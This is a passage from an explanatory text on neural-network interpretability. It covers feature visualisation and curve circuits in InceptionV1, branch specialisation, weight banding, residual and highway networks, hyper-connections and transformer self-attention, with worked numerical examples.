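Here aⱼ(x) is the unit's activity, R(x) is a penalty on images that look unnatural, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The search starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the image slightly in the direction that raises the score. Backpropagation calculates that direction as it does in training, but the weights stay fixed and the pixels change.

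The result may be a curve, a patch of fur or a dog's snout. Without the penalty, the search often produces fine, noisy patterns that excite the unit strongly but are hard for a person to interpret. The penalty makes the picture easier to recognise, so the picture depends partly on the researcher's idea of what a sensible image looks like.

Dumitru Erhan and colleagues used this kind of search as early as 2009. As Barez and colleagues recount, Zeiler and Fergus (2014) applied other visualisation techniques to AlexNet and found edge detectors in its early layers and detectors of increasingly complex patterns in later layers. Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert then improved the search method in *Feature Visualization* (2017), published in the online journal Distill.

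### The Circuits programme and its curve detectors

*Zoom In* (2020) opened the Circuits thread, a series of Distill articles. In it, Olah and colleagues proposed that networks consist of understandable features, that the weights between features form understandable circuits, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. They define a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activity, such as 0.6 times one unit plus 0.8 times another. In the simplest case, the direction lies along a single unit. A "unit" here is a whole feature map.

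The researchers' main test case was a family of ten units in mixed3b, InceptionV1's second module, that seemed to detect curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each unit responds to a different orientation. Several kinds of evidence support this description. Feature visualisation produces curves for these units, and the photographs that activate them most strongly contain curves. When the researchers drew a curve and gradually rotated it, one unit stopped responding as the unit for the next orientation became active. Units in later layers use the outputs of these units to detect shapes that contain curves, such as circles.

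*Curve Detectors*, another article in the series, distinguishes several claims that such evidence might support. It is fairly easy to show that the image contains a curve whenever one of these units is strongly active. It is harder to show that the unit responds to the curve itself and not to something that usually accompanies curves, or that it responds to many kinds of curves. Feature visualisation helps show that the unit responds to the curve itself, because a search that starts from noise would be unlikely to produce a curve if the unit responded to something else.

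This is causal evidence about what activates the unit, but not about how the unit affects the final classification. Ablation can provide evidence of that effect. When the researchers removed another InceptionV1 unit, which detects animal heads and necks facing right, the network misclassified animals facing right.

### Reading and rebuilding the curve circuit

With the units labelled, the researchers could turn to the weights between them. Suppose a curve detector reads three maps that detect rising, level and falling lines, and has these weights:

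| Position in the patch | Rising line | Level line | Falling line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Top | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Right | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bottom | 0 | −1 | 0 |

An arch has a rising line on the left, a level line at the top and a falling line on the right, so its total is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The same curve upside down gives −3. A straight rising line through the left and right of the patch gives 1 − 1 = 0. With a bias of −1 and rectification, the unit outputs 2 for the arch and 0 for the other two. Rotating the whole arrangement by 180 degrees gives a detector for the upside-down curve.

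The actual circuit works on similar principles. The curve detectors in mixed3b are excited by simpler line and curve detectors whose orientations fit along the arc, and inhibited by those with opposing orientations. The weights of one curve detector look like a rotated copy of another's, so a single explanation covers the whole family. The detectors receive input from the layer below through the 32 units of their branch's 1 × 1 convolution. Connecting a curve detector with the line detectors beneath it therefore requires multiplying the weights through these units, and the result is only approximate because the units rectify their outputs.

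Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, tested their understanding of InceptionV1's curve detectors by rebuilding the circuit. One of them wrote a short program that set the weights of hundreds of units across five layers, following the group's explanation and without copying weights from the trained network. When they showed both networks drawn curves with a range of radii and orientations, the hand-built detectors responded roughly as the trained ones did. The hand-built version handled variations in colour and texture less well.

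This is stronger evidence than a plausible story about the weights, because a wrong or vague explanation would probably not have produced a working detector. It shows that the proposed mechanism is sufficient to detect drawn curves, but not that it accounts for everything the trained units do. The trouble with colour and texture suggests that the mechanism leaves something out. The explanation is therefore more faithful to the original computation for line drawings than for photographs.

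The researchers found units they had not expected, as well as curve detectors, which they might have found because they expected a vision system to have them. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a family of unexpected units that respond where fine detail on one side meets smooth texture on the other. These units probably help the network find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. The index of the series on Distill reports curve detectors in every vision model that the researchers had explored in detail.

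### Features that gather in one branch

All ten curve detectors are in the 5 × 5 branch of mixed3b. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues (2021) examined whether this was part of a wider pattern by recording which branch each type of feature appeared in.

| 5 × 5 branch of | Units in the branch | What gathers there |
|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | 32 of 256 | all 9 units that distinguish colour from black and white |
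| mixed3b | 96 of 480 | all 30 curve-related units, and an unusually large number of boundary, eye and fur detectors |
| mixed4a | 48 of 512 | apparently complex shapes and three-dimensional geometry |

If each unit were equally likely to be anywhere in the layer, the probability of finding all nine colour units in an eighth of mixed3a would be about (1/8)⁹, or 7 in a billion. For the 30 curve-related units, it would be about (1/5)³⁰, or 1 in 10²¹. The researchers chose the categories themselves and could have looked for clusters in many others, but these probabilities are too small for chance to explain the clustering. They could not make the same calculation for mixed4a because they had no complete list of its units.

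These figures rule out chance, but filter size could still explain the specialisation. The 5 × 5 branch has the largest filters in each module, and a curve might need a large filter. Voss and colleagues replied that mixed3a and mixed3b are neighbouring layers with fairly similar features, yet the 5 × 5 branch has no curve detectors in mixed3a and no colour detectors in mixed3b. Filter size is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, though the two layers are not identical. AlexNet is a clearer case, because the two halves of its first layer specialise even though they have the same number and size of filters.

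The group explains this by a feedback loop during training. If a few colour units happen to form at the start of one branch, only later units in that branch can use them directly, so training is more likely to produce later colour units there. These in turn make further colour units at the start of the branch more useful. Voss and colleagues called this an intuition and did not prove it. Brokman and Gilboa (2022), in *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition*, described earlier observations of the effect as qualitative and analysed how gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of the weights, contributes to it. In their image-generating networks, separate branches came to produce an animal's fur, whiskers and spots.

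A feedback loop explains why features gather, but not why colour separates from brightness every time. The split recurred when the group retrained AlexNet, when they divided the first layers of other architectures in two, and when they trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs, instead of ImageNet. They suspected that the same division exists in networks without branches. To test this, they took the weights between the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, which have no branches, ignored their signs, and applied singular value decomposition, a method that finds the main patterns in which units of one layer connect strongly to units of the next. The leading pattern separated colour units from black-and-white ones. The next seemed to follow frequency, or how fine the detail a unit detects.

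This suggested that a layer with more than two branches should also divide by frequency. The group trained a small network whose first layer had four branches, and the branches did specialise in roughly that way:

- fine black-and-white patterns
- medium, mostly black-and-white patterns
- medium colour patterns
- coarse colour patterns

This result is stronger evidence for having been predicted in advance, although it comes from one small network. Together, these experiments suggest that the division comes from the photographs and the task, and that branches fix where in the network it appears. An investigator could see from a diagram of AlexNet that its two halves might specialise, but not that one would specialise in colour.

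Specialisation was easiest to see where a branch made up a small part of its layer. In AlexNet's later layers, Voss and colleagues saw only dozens of small clusters of units and were not confident that these were more than noise. They had the impression that branches for curves were common in other networks, but they had carefully studied only the one in mixed3b.

### How pooling leaves bands in the weights

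*Weight Banding* (Petrov, Voss and colleagues, 2021) reports a clearer effect of architecture on learned weights. In the last convolutional layer of InceptionV1 and two other common vision networks, ResNet50 and VGG19, nearly all the filters have horizontal stripes. The weights change from the top of a filter to the bottom but hardly at all from left to right. AlexNet does not have the stripes. Ludwig Schubert, who discovered them, first thought they were a bug.

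The group suspected that the cause was the global average pooling that follows this layer. If one map detects a sky-like texture, its average is the same whether the texture is at the top or bottom of the photograph. A filter that responds differently to what is above and below can preserve some information about position before the averaging removes it. AlexNet doesn't need such filters, because its fully connected layers have a separate weight for every position.

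To test the explanation, the group changed one part of a simplified network at a time and trained it again:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Rotate all the images by 90 degrees | The stripes become vertical |
| Remove global average pooling | The stripes disappear |
| Average each row but keep the rows separate | The stripes disappear from the last layer and appear in the one before it |

Removing the pooling also gave the fully connected layer 49 times as many parameters (7 × 7), and the network overfitted. The row-averaging result surprised the researchers, and the explanation does not obviously predict it, since the final layer still had access to vertical position. When they retrained the larger networks, removing the pooling had the expected effect in InceptionV1 and ResNet50 but not in VGG19, although rotating the images still rotated the stripes in VGG19.

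Despite these exceptions, this is better evidence that the architecture is the cause than the comparison between NETtalk and Hinton's family-tree network, because the researchers changed the architecture while keeping the task the same. The stripes form because of the pooling step, but their direction comes from the data, since up and down matter more than left and right in photographs.

### Units with several meanings

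Many units in InceptionV1 are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated features. Olah and colleagues described one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualisation may show only one of these features, and a label based on that picture would then be wrong for many photographs. A large weight from this unit is also ambiguous, because it could contribute to the next unit's response to cats, to cars or to both.

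Some of this mixing seems to arise even after the network has formed a clean feature. In one part of InceptionV1, a unit detects cars by combining windows above with wheels below. The next layer spreads this information over several units that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues suggested that a network can save units this way, since dogs and cars seldom occupy the same place in an image. This would be a form of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units.

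The curve detectors were a favourable case to study because they respond to a simple shape that researchers can draw, rotate and resize, and because they belong to a family of similar detectors. The research on them shows that some circuits can be understood in detail, but we can't infer from this what share of the network could be understood the same way.

Another weakness of feature visualisation is that people have to interpret the pictures. Judy Borowski and colleagues measured how well they do this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2021). Participants studied images that excited a unit in InceptionV1, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. They were right 82 per cent of the time after studying synthetic images from feature visualisation and 92 per cent after studying ordinary photographs. Guessing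 would have given 50 per cent. The advantage of photographs also held for randomly chosen units, so it did not come from hand-picking examples.

Roland Zimmermann and colleagues set a harder task in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). Participants had to predict how covering part of a photograph would affect a unit. They were right 60 per cent of the time with no help, 68 per cent with feature visualisations, and 66 to 67 per cent with alternatives such as photographs. The synthetic images are useful, but they add little to what ordinary photographs show. Photographs contain many things that tend to occur together, however, and a synthetic image can also show which of them the unit needs.

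Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, criticised feature visualisation for leaving most of the interpretation to the user. Their method starts with photographs of one class, groups image regions that produce similar activity in a layer, and treats each group as a concept. It then uses the slope of the later layer's response to estimate how much a concept in one layer contributes to a concept in another. In VGG16, a relative of VGG19, wheels and patches of asphalt both contributed to a later concept of a wheel on a road, which helped the network recognise tow trucks. The method does not need each unit to have one meaning, because a concept is a pattern over many units, but a person still has to name the groups.

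### Sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1

Researchers have since returned to InceptionV1 with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that this method found additional curve detectors whose orientations fill gaps between the known ones. The method also separated some polysemantic units into features with clearer meanings. Although researchers had studied the curve detectors more closely than any other family of units, they had missed these orientations because they looked for one feature per unit, and the missing orientations did not have their own units.

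Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, applied a version of the method to the five modules from mixed4a to mixed4e, where many units are hard to label. He found examples of specialisation in the 5 × 5 branch and one of the 1 × 1 branches of every module. Branches with the same filter size also tended to have similar features across modules. This pattern fits less well with Voss and colleagues' argument from mixed3a and mixed3b, where the 5 × 5 branches specialised in different things. Filter size may matter more in the later modules than in the early ones. But Bozoukov's evidence consists of examples, and a proper test would require retraining the network with the same branches and filters of equal size.

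## Residual networks: connections that skip layers

AlexNet has eight layers with weights, and by 2015 the leading image networks had between 16 and 30. Adding more layers of the same kind then stopped helping. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained "plain" networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and found that one with 56 layers made more errors than one with 20, even on the training images, so overfitting cannot be the reason.

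This is odd, because the deeper network could match the shallower one. Its first 20 layers could do what the 20-layer network does, and the other 36 could pass their input on unchanged. So a solution at least as good exists, but training fails to find it. Kaiming He and colleagues addressed this by adding connections that carry input past layers unchanged.

### A block that adds to its input

A residual network consists of blocks, each a short stack of two or three layers with a skip connection around it. The skip connection carries the block's input past the stack and adds it to the stack's output:

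x(l+1) = x(l) + F(x(l))

Here x(l) is the activity entering block l, and F is the function the stack computes, with different weights in each block. If a block's weights are all zero, it copies its input exactly, whereas a plain layer must learn a particular set of nonzero weights to do the same.

Kaiming He and colleagues compared plain and residual networks on ImageNet. The figures are the percentages of validation images for which the network's top prediction was wrong.

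| Layers | Plain | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

The comparison isolates the effect of the skip connections, because they add no parameters and the two networks in each row are otherwise the same. At 18 layers, they make little difference to accuracy, though the residual network learns faster. Going from 18 to 34 layers makes the plain network slightly worse but improves the residual network by almost 3 points.

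On CIFAR-10, residual networks' test error fell from 8.75 per cent with 20 layers to 6.97 with 56 and an average of 6.61 with 110, while a plain network with 110 layers had an error above 60 per cent. A residual network with 1,202 layers also trained without difficulty, but its test error rose to 7.93 per cent, which He and colleagues attributed to overfitting. A combination of six of their residual networks won the 2015 ImageNet competition with a top-five error of 3.57 per cent, compared with 15.3 for AlexNet three years earlier.

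### What the addition does for the gradient

Applying the rule repeatedly gives the activity at a later block N as a sum:

x(N) = x(l) + F(x(l)) + F(x(l+1)) + … + F(x(N−1))

By the chain rule, the slope of the loss L with respect to the earlier activity is

∂L/∂x(l) = ∂L/∂x(N) × (1 + ∂/∂x(l) [F(x(l)) + … + F(x(N−1))])

The 1 comes from the skip connections. Because of it, the slope at block N reaches every earlier block undiminished, whatever the weights in between. In a plain network, the slope is a product with one factor per layer, and this product can shrink towards zero, as it does over time in a simple recurrent network.

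He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, tested this by altering the skip connections of a 110-layer network with 54 blocks, whose original error was 6.61 per cent. When every skip connection halved its signal, the 1 became 0.5⁵⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷, and the error stayed above 20 per cent. Halving both the skip connection and the stack's output gave an error of 12.35 per cent, and putting a learned 1 × 1 convolution on each skip connection gave 12.22 per cent. The convolutions could have learned to copy their input, so that network could represent anything the original could, and its higher error came from difficulty in training.

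The equations are exact only for the version in the 2016 paper. The original network rectified the sum after every addition. The 2016 version moved the rectification inside the stack, which lowered the 110-layer network's error to 6.37 per cent.

It is less certain that vanishing gradients held plain networks back. In the 2015 paper, He and colleagues called this unlikely because their plain networks used batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activity across a group of examples, and the gradients had a healthy size. They conjectured that deep plain networks learn extremely slowly, although tripling the training time did not remove the problem. The starting point may also matter. The stacks in their trained residual networks generally had small outputs, so a block that begins close to copying its input may already be close to a good solution.

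### Highway networks

A few months before the first residual network, Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, had trained very deep networks with a gated skip connection borrowed from the LSTM's additive memory:

y = T(x) ⊙ H(x) + (1 − T(x)) ⊙ x

H is an ordinary layer and T is a gate between 0 and 1, computed from the input. Where T is near 0, the output is a copy of the input, and where T is near 1, the output is H's result. A residual network has no gate and always adds the input to the layer's result.

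In a fuller paper, *Training Very Deep Networks* (2015), the same researchers forced one layer at a time to copy its input. In a 50-layer network trained on handwritten digits, about 60 per cent of the layers contributed almost nothing. In one trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of object, removing any one of the first 40 or so layers noticeably harmed performance. The two networks had the same kind of wiring, so the number of layers they used depended on the task.

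Experiments by He and colleagues in 2016 seemed to show that gates harm performance, since their best network with highway-style gates had an error of 8.70 per cent. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, replied that those gates had used 1 × 1 filters, which cover far less of the image than the layers they controlled. When the gates and layers had filters of the same size, a 50-layer highway network came close to a residual one on ImageNet, with a top-five error of 7.53 per cent against 7.17. Gating clearly helped in a language model.

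### Three blocks as eight paths

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, proposed looking at a residual network as a collection of paths. With three blocks f₁, f₂ and f₃ and the input y₀, the output is

y₃ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)) + f₃(y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)))

At each of the three blocks, the signal can go through the stack of layers or around it, which gives 2³ = 8 routes. Suppose the three stacks multiply their inputs by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 respectively, and the network's input is 1.

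| Path length | Blocks on the path | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1 |
| 1 | f₁, f₂ or f₃ | 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8 |
| 2 | f₁ and f₂, f₁ and f₃, or f₂ and f₃ | 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.17 |
| 3 | all three | 0.01 |

The total is 1.98, which equals 1.5 × 1.2 × 1.1. Deleting the second block removes the four paths through it and leaves a total of 1.65. A plain network made of the same blocks has only the last path.

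Real blocks are nonlinear, so although the eight routes still exist in the wiring, the output can't be split into a separate contribution from each. For example, if f₂ outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 1, two signals of 0.6 produce 0.2 when they arrive together, but each alone produces nothing. The expansion is still exact for gradients, because the slope of the whole network at a given input is (1 + f₃′)(1 + f₂′)(1 + f₁′), where each f′ is the slope of one block.

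### Deleting and reordering blocks

To find out whether the paths depend on one another, Veit and colleagues deleted parts of trained networks without retraining them. Removing any single layer from a 15-layer VGG network, which has no skip connections, reduced its performance on CIFAR-10 to chance. In a 110-layer residual network with 54 blocks, removing one block usually made no noticeable difference. Removing one of the few blocks that reduce the resolution of the feature maps had a modest effect. A 200-layer residual network on ImageNet gave similar results.

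The error rose smoothly as the researchers deleted more blocks. It was around 20 per cent with 10 blocks removed, compared with about 6 per cent for the intact network, and performance was severely degraded with 20 removed. The researchers also swapped randomly chosen pairs of blocks, which put some later transformations before earlier ones, and the error again grew gradually with the amount of disorder.

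The 54 blocks form 2⁵⁴ paths. Most paths pass through roughly half the blocks, and more than 95 per cent pass through between 19 and 35. Veit and colleagues measured the gradient along individual paths by sending it through the layers of randomly chosen blocks and around those of the rest. The gradient shrank roughly exponentially with path length. When they multiplied the gradient at each length by the number of paths of that length, they found that almost all of the total gradient came through paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45 per cent of all paths.

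A simple calculation reproduces this range. If each block on a path multiplies the size of the gradient by r, paths of length k together contribute in proportion to C(54, k) rᵏ, where C(54, k) is the number of ways to choose k blocks. This is a binomial distribution with a mean of 54r/(1 + r). For r = 0.25 the mean is 10.8, and about 95 per cent of the total lies between 5 and 17. The estimate is rough because gradients along different paths can point in different directions and partly cancel.

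The researchers then trained a new network in which only 23 randomly chosen blocks were active for each batch of images, so path lengths centred on 11.5. Its error was 5.96 per cent, not statistically different from the 6.10 per cent for ordinary training. Long paths are therefore unnecessary in training, but the finished network had all its blocks switched on and may still have used long paths.

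Path lengths also help to explain the effect of deleting blocks. Removing 10 of the 54 blocks leaves only 0.1 per cent of all paths intact, but shorter paths are more likely to survive. About 8 per cent of the paths of length 11 remain, compared with 0.04 per cent of those of length 27.

### Averaging or refining

Veit and colleagues concluded that a residual network behaves like an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are averaged. Losing one member of a large ensemble makes little difference, and performance declines smoothly as more are lost.

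The comparison has limits, which they acknowledged by writing that residual networks are not strict ensembles. Every one of the 2⁵⁴ paths is built from the same 54 blocks, and any two blocks appear together on a quarter of them. Averaging works best when the members make independent errors. If n members each have an error of variance σ² and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the average has an error of variance

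σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

When the correlation between ensemble members is ρ = 0.5, averaging cannot reduce the variance below half that of a single member, however many members there are. The paths in a residual network share weights and are trained together, so they are unlikely to be close to independent, and their enormous number is a poor measure of how much averaging takes place.

Greff and colleagues asked how later blocks can still work if deleting one block changes the input to all of them. They proposed that the blocks between two changes of resolution all work on the same representation. The first block provides a rough estimate of each feature and the rest improve it, so deleting one block gives the next a slightly worse version of its usual input. This would also explain why the blocks that change resolution matter more, and why VGG fails when a layer is deleted, since each of its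 layers produces a new representation that the next layer depends on.

To test this, they measured how far each unit in a 50-layer residual network was from its final value within its group of blocks. In three of the four groups the average difference was close to zero, and in all four its spread shrank from block to block. The shrinking spread is weaker evidence than it looks, because in any running sum the distance to the final value tends to fall as fewer terms remain to be added. More direct support came from the nine image patches that most excited one unit at each of three successive blocks. At first, three of the nine were light sources and six were bright reflections. Later, eight were reflections, so the unit had become more selective while still responding mainly to reflections.

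Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, found that residual networks both form new representations and refine existing ones. When a block adds a small F to the activity h, the loss L changes by approximately F · ∂L/∂h, so a useful block should make this product negative. All the blocks in their networks did so on average, the later ones most strongly. But any small addition that lowers the loss must do this, so the result does not show that a block is refining existing features.

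Their deletions are more informative. In a network of ten equally sized blocks, deleting one of the first few changed the activity greatly, and deleting the very first was catastrophic, while deleting most later blocks had little effect. The standard 110-layer network showed no such drastic drop. Jastrzębski and colleagues attributed the difference to the extra convolutional layers on the standard network's main path, which can form new representations themselves. In a network without such layers, the first blocks have to do this, so the wiring predicts something about what a block will do.

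### Layers without fixed stages

In a plain network, the fifth layer can use only what the fourth passes on, so every layer is a necessary stage. In a residual network, each block receives the sum of all earlier outputs. A feature from block 3 can go directly to block 9, so anyone tracing a circuit has to consider connections between all pairs of blocks. The 110-layer network has 54 blocks, which make 54 × 53/2 = 1,431 pairs. Because a computation can skip blocks, the number of layers is also a poor guide to how many steps it takes.

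Deleting a block can also understate its role, as ablation does when two units carry the same information. Suppose two blocks each add 3 to the score of the correct class. If the best wrong class has a score of 4, removing either block changes the answer, because 3 is less than 4. If the best wrong class has a score of 2, removing either block does not change the answer, even though each block adds just as much to the score. Accuracy changes only when answers change, and later blocks may also respond to the altered sum in a way that partly compensates for the missing block.

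### How language models use their depth

Large language models are transformers, which also add each layer's output to a running sum, known as the residual stream. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B while it processed maths problems. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model hardly changed what later layers added to the sum, but it affected the model's prediction about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. Measuring only the effect on later layers would therefore have made the second half seem unimportant.

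Csordás and colleagues inferred that the second half of the layers mostly adjusts the probabilities of the next token (a word or piece of a word), with each layer working largely independently. They applied the model's output layer to the running sum at intermediate depths and found that the predictions began to resemble the final one around the middle. The models did not rely more on deeper layers for harder problems. When the researchers fitted linear maps between the layers of a shallow and a deep model, layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the deeper model had spread similar steps over more layers. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, described a similar progression as "Guess-then-Refine". The top predictions in early layers are mostly common tokens, which later layers replace as they incorporate the context.

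Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, reached a conclusion closer to the ensemble view. In the model Pythia-410m, the middle layers changed the activity by similarly small angles for 99.6 per cent of tokens, and deeper models of the same family made smaller changes per layer. If layers refined an estimate smoothly, successive changes should point in similar directions, but they were only weakly related. If layers instead average out errors, the part of the loss due to limited depth should halve when depth doubles, because the average of n independent errors has a variance proportional to 1/n. In a fit to about 200 results from the Chinchilla family of models, this part of the loss fell as depth to the power of −1.2 ± 0.3. That agrees with averaging but does not prove it, since smooth refinement can also produce a power law. Liu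 and colleagues excluded the first and last layers from this account because those layers change the activity much more.

Similar activity in neighbouring layers is not in itself a sign of wasted depth. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, calculated what would happen if every layer added something entirely new. Suppose all the additions have the same size and are uncorrelated. On a standard scale of similarity from 0 to 1, the sums after layers l and m, with l the smaller, then have a similarity of l/m. Layers 30 and 32 would score 0.94, although layers 31 and 32 had repeated nothing. The researchers combined the similarities of all pairs of layers into an "effective depth", which for L such layers is

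2L/(L + 1)

This is always below 2, however deep the network. Fifteen of the 16 language models they measured fell 20 to 44 per cent below this value, largely because their layers' additions were correlated. The weak relation that Liu and colleagues found doesn't necessarily contradict this, because the two groups measured different things. The similarity scale ignores rotations, so two layers can add vectors at right angles to each other and still arrange a set of texts in the same pattern.

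### Several skip paths instead of one

Hyper-connections, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, replace the single running sum with several parallel streams. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a family of language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives the rule as

X(l+1) = B X(l) + C F(A X(l))

X holds all the streams. A combines them into one input for the block, C distributes the block's output among them, and B mixes the streams on the skip path. Each layer has its own learned A, B and C. An ordinary residual network is the case with one stream and A, B and C all equal to 1.

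Learned mixing brings back the problem He and colleagues found when they scaled the skip connections. If B enlarges the streams by 10 per cent at each of 60 layers, the signal grows about 300-fold. To prevent this, DeepSeek's paper *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) requires B to be doubly stochastic, meaning that its entries are never negative and every row and column adds up to 1. The product of two doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so the property holds over any number of layers. DeepSeek-V4 uses this version.

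Suppose two streams have the values 4 and 2, and B has the rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75). Mixing gives 3.5 and 2.5, so the total is still 6. If A averages the streams, the block receives 3. If the block outputs 1 and C sends this to the first stream only, the new values are 4.5 and 2.5, and the total has grown by 1, the block's output.

The constraint thus preserves the streams' total but not their separate values. If the layers added nothing further, this B would halve the difference between the streams at every layer, reducing it from 2 to about 0.002 after ten layers. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) argues that the constraint limits what a network can express. In practice, DeepSeek's method meets the constraint only approximately, as *KromHC* (2026) points out, because it rescales the rows and columns in turn for a fixed number of rounds, 20 according to *mHC-lite*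 (2026).

Methods that assume one running sum need changes before they fit such a model. In an ordinary residual network, the output of block i enters the input of every later block j with a coefficient of 1, before any normalisation. With hyper-connections the coefficient is

Aⱼ Bⱼ₋₁ … Bᵢ₊₁ Cᵢ

An investigator can still split a block's input into contributions from earlier blocks, but has to calculate this number for each pair of blocks, and again for each input if the mixing depends on the input. Applying the output layer to an intermediate state, as Csordás and colleagues did, also requires choosing how to combine the streams. Deleting a block becomes ambiguous too, because setting F to zero leaves the mixing in place while bypassing the whole layer removes it, and the two experiments can give different results.

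## The transformer: connections computed from the input

In most of the networks described so far, training sets how strongly two units connect, and the input changes only the activity that passes between them. The gates of an LSTM are a partial exception, because they scale a signal according to the input. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer in 2017. A transformer language model goes further than an LSTM by calculating, for each new text, how strongly each position connects to every earlier one.

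### Self-attention worked by hand

A transformer turns each token of a text into a vector and keeps a separate residual stream for each position. Attention heads carry information from one position to another. A head has four learned matrices and uses three of them to calculate a query, a key and a value from the vector xᵢ at each position i:

qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ, kᵢ = W_K xᵢ, vᵢ = W_V xᵢ

The query at position i and the key at position j give a score, where d is the number of entries in a query. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

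sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

The head adds W_O Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ to the residual stream at position i. In models that generate text, the sums cover only position i and earlier positions, since the later tokens do not exist yet.

To continue "dogs very often" with "bark" rather than "barks", a model needs the noun's number at the position of "often". Suppose each token's vector has three entries: the first is 1 for a noun, the second is 1 for an adverb, and the third is 1 for plural or −1 for singular. Entries that don't apply are 0. "Dogs" is then (1, 0, 1), and "very" and "often" are both (0, 1, 0). The head has d = 1. Its query is the adverb entry, its key is twice the noun entry, and its value is the number entry. The query of "often" is 1, so "dogs" scores 2 and the other tokens score 0. The weight on "dogs" is e² / (e² + 1 + 1) = 7.39 / 9.39 ≈ 0.79.

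| Text | Weight on token 1 | Weight on token 2 | Weight on token 3 | Number moved to "often" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs very often | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.79 |
| small dogs often | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.79 |
| dog very often | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 | −0.79 |

All three rows use the same matrices, but the strongest connection runs to the first position in one text and to the second in another. NETtalk would have needed separate weights for each position. A head in the smallest GPT-2 model has about 197,000 weights in its four matrices and uses them to calculate 500,500 connection strengths for a text of 1,000 tokens.

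The formulas ignore word order, so "very dogs often" would give the same result as "dogs very often". Models therefore supply the position separately, for instance by adding a position vector to each token. The weights must add up to 1 even when no key matches the query, and the weight often goes to the first token. *From Attention to Activation* reports that 98 per cent of the heads in popular models such as Llama attend most to the first token, and attributes this to the softmax.

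Attention includes convolution as a special case. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that any convolution can be written as a set of attention heads that each attend to one fixed relative position. A 5 by 5 filter like those in LeCun's digit networks would correspond to 25 such heads. In those networks the designer chose the neighbourhood, whereas a transformer has to learn which positions to connect.

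### Dense blocks between the attention layers

A feed-forward block follows each attention layer and adds W₂ f(W₁x) to the residual stream. Its hidden units are fully connected to its inputs and outputs. The block applies the same weights to each position separately, so only attention can bring in information from other tokens.

If the residual stream has width D, the hidden layer usually has 4D units, and the two matrices contain 2 × 4D² = 8D² weights. The four attention matrices contain 4D² weights across all heads. The dense blocks therefore have two thirds of the layer's weights, and more in models with grouped-query attention, where several heads share their keys and values. In GPT-3, which has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, the dense blocks contain about 116 billion of the layers' roughly 174 billion weights.

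This limits what a study of attention can explain. Elhage and colleagues analysed attention-only models because they had made little progress in understanding the hidden units of the dense blocks. They noted that their method applies to less than one third of a normal model, since many attention heads interact with those blocks.

### Rotating the residual stream

Every layer reads the residual stream through a matrix and writes to it through another. This leaves the coordinates of the stream largely arbitrary. Let R be a rotation, so that RᵀR is the identity. Replace every vector x in the stream by Rx, every reading matrix W_in by W_in Rᵀ, and every writing matrix W_out by R W_out. Each layer then receives

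(W_in Rᵀ)(Rx) = W_in x

which is what it received before, so the network computes the same function.

For example, a model might represent a plural noun as (1, 0), and a later unit might detect it with the weights (1, 0). Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees turns each into about (0.71, 0.71), and their dot product is still 1. Someone examining the coordinates one at a time would find a "plural" coordinate only in the original version. Both versions have a "plural" direction, so it is natural to interpret directions instead of coordinates.

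The hidden units in a transformer's dense blocks, like those in NETtalk, can be reordered without changing the network's output if the weights are adjusted to match, but their activations can't be arbitrarily rotated. The residual stream can be rotated this way because no activation function acts on its coordinates separately.

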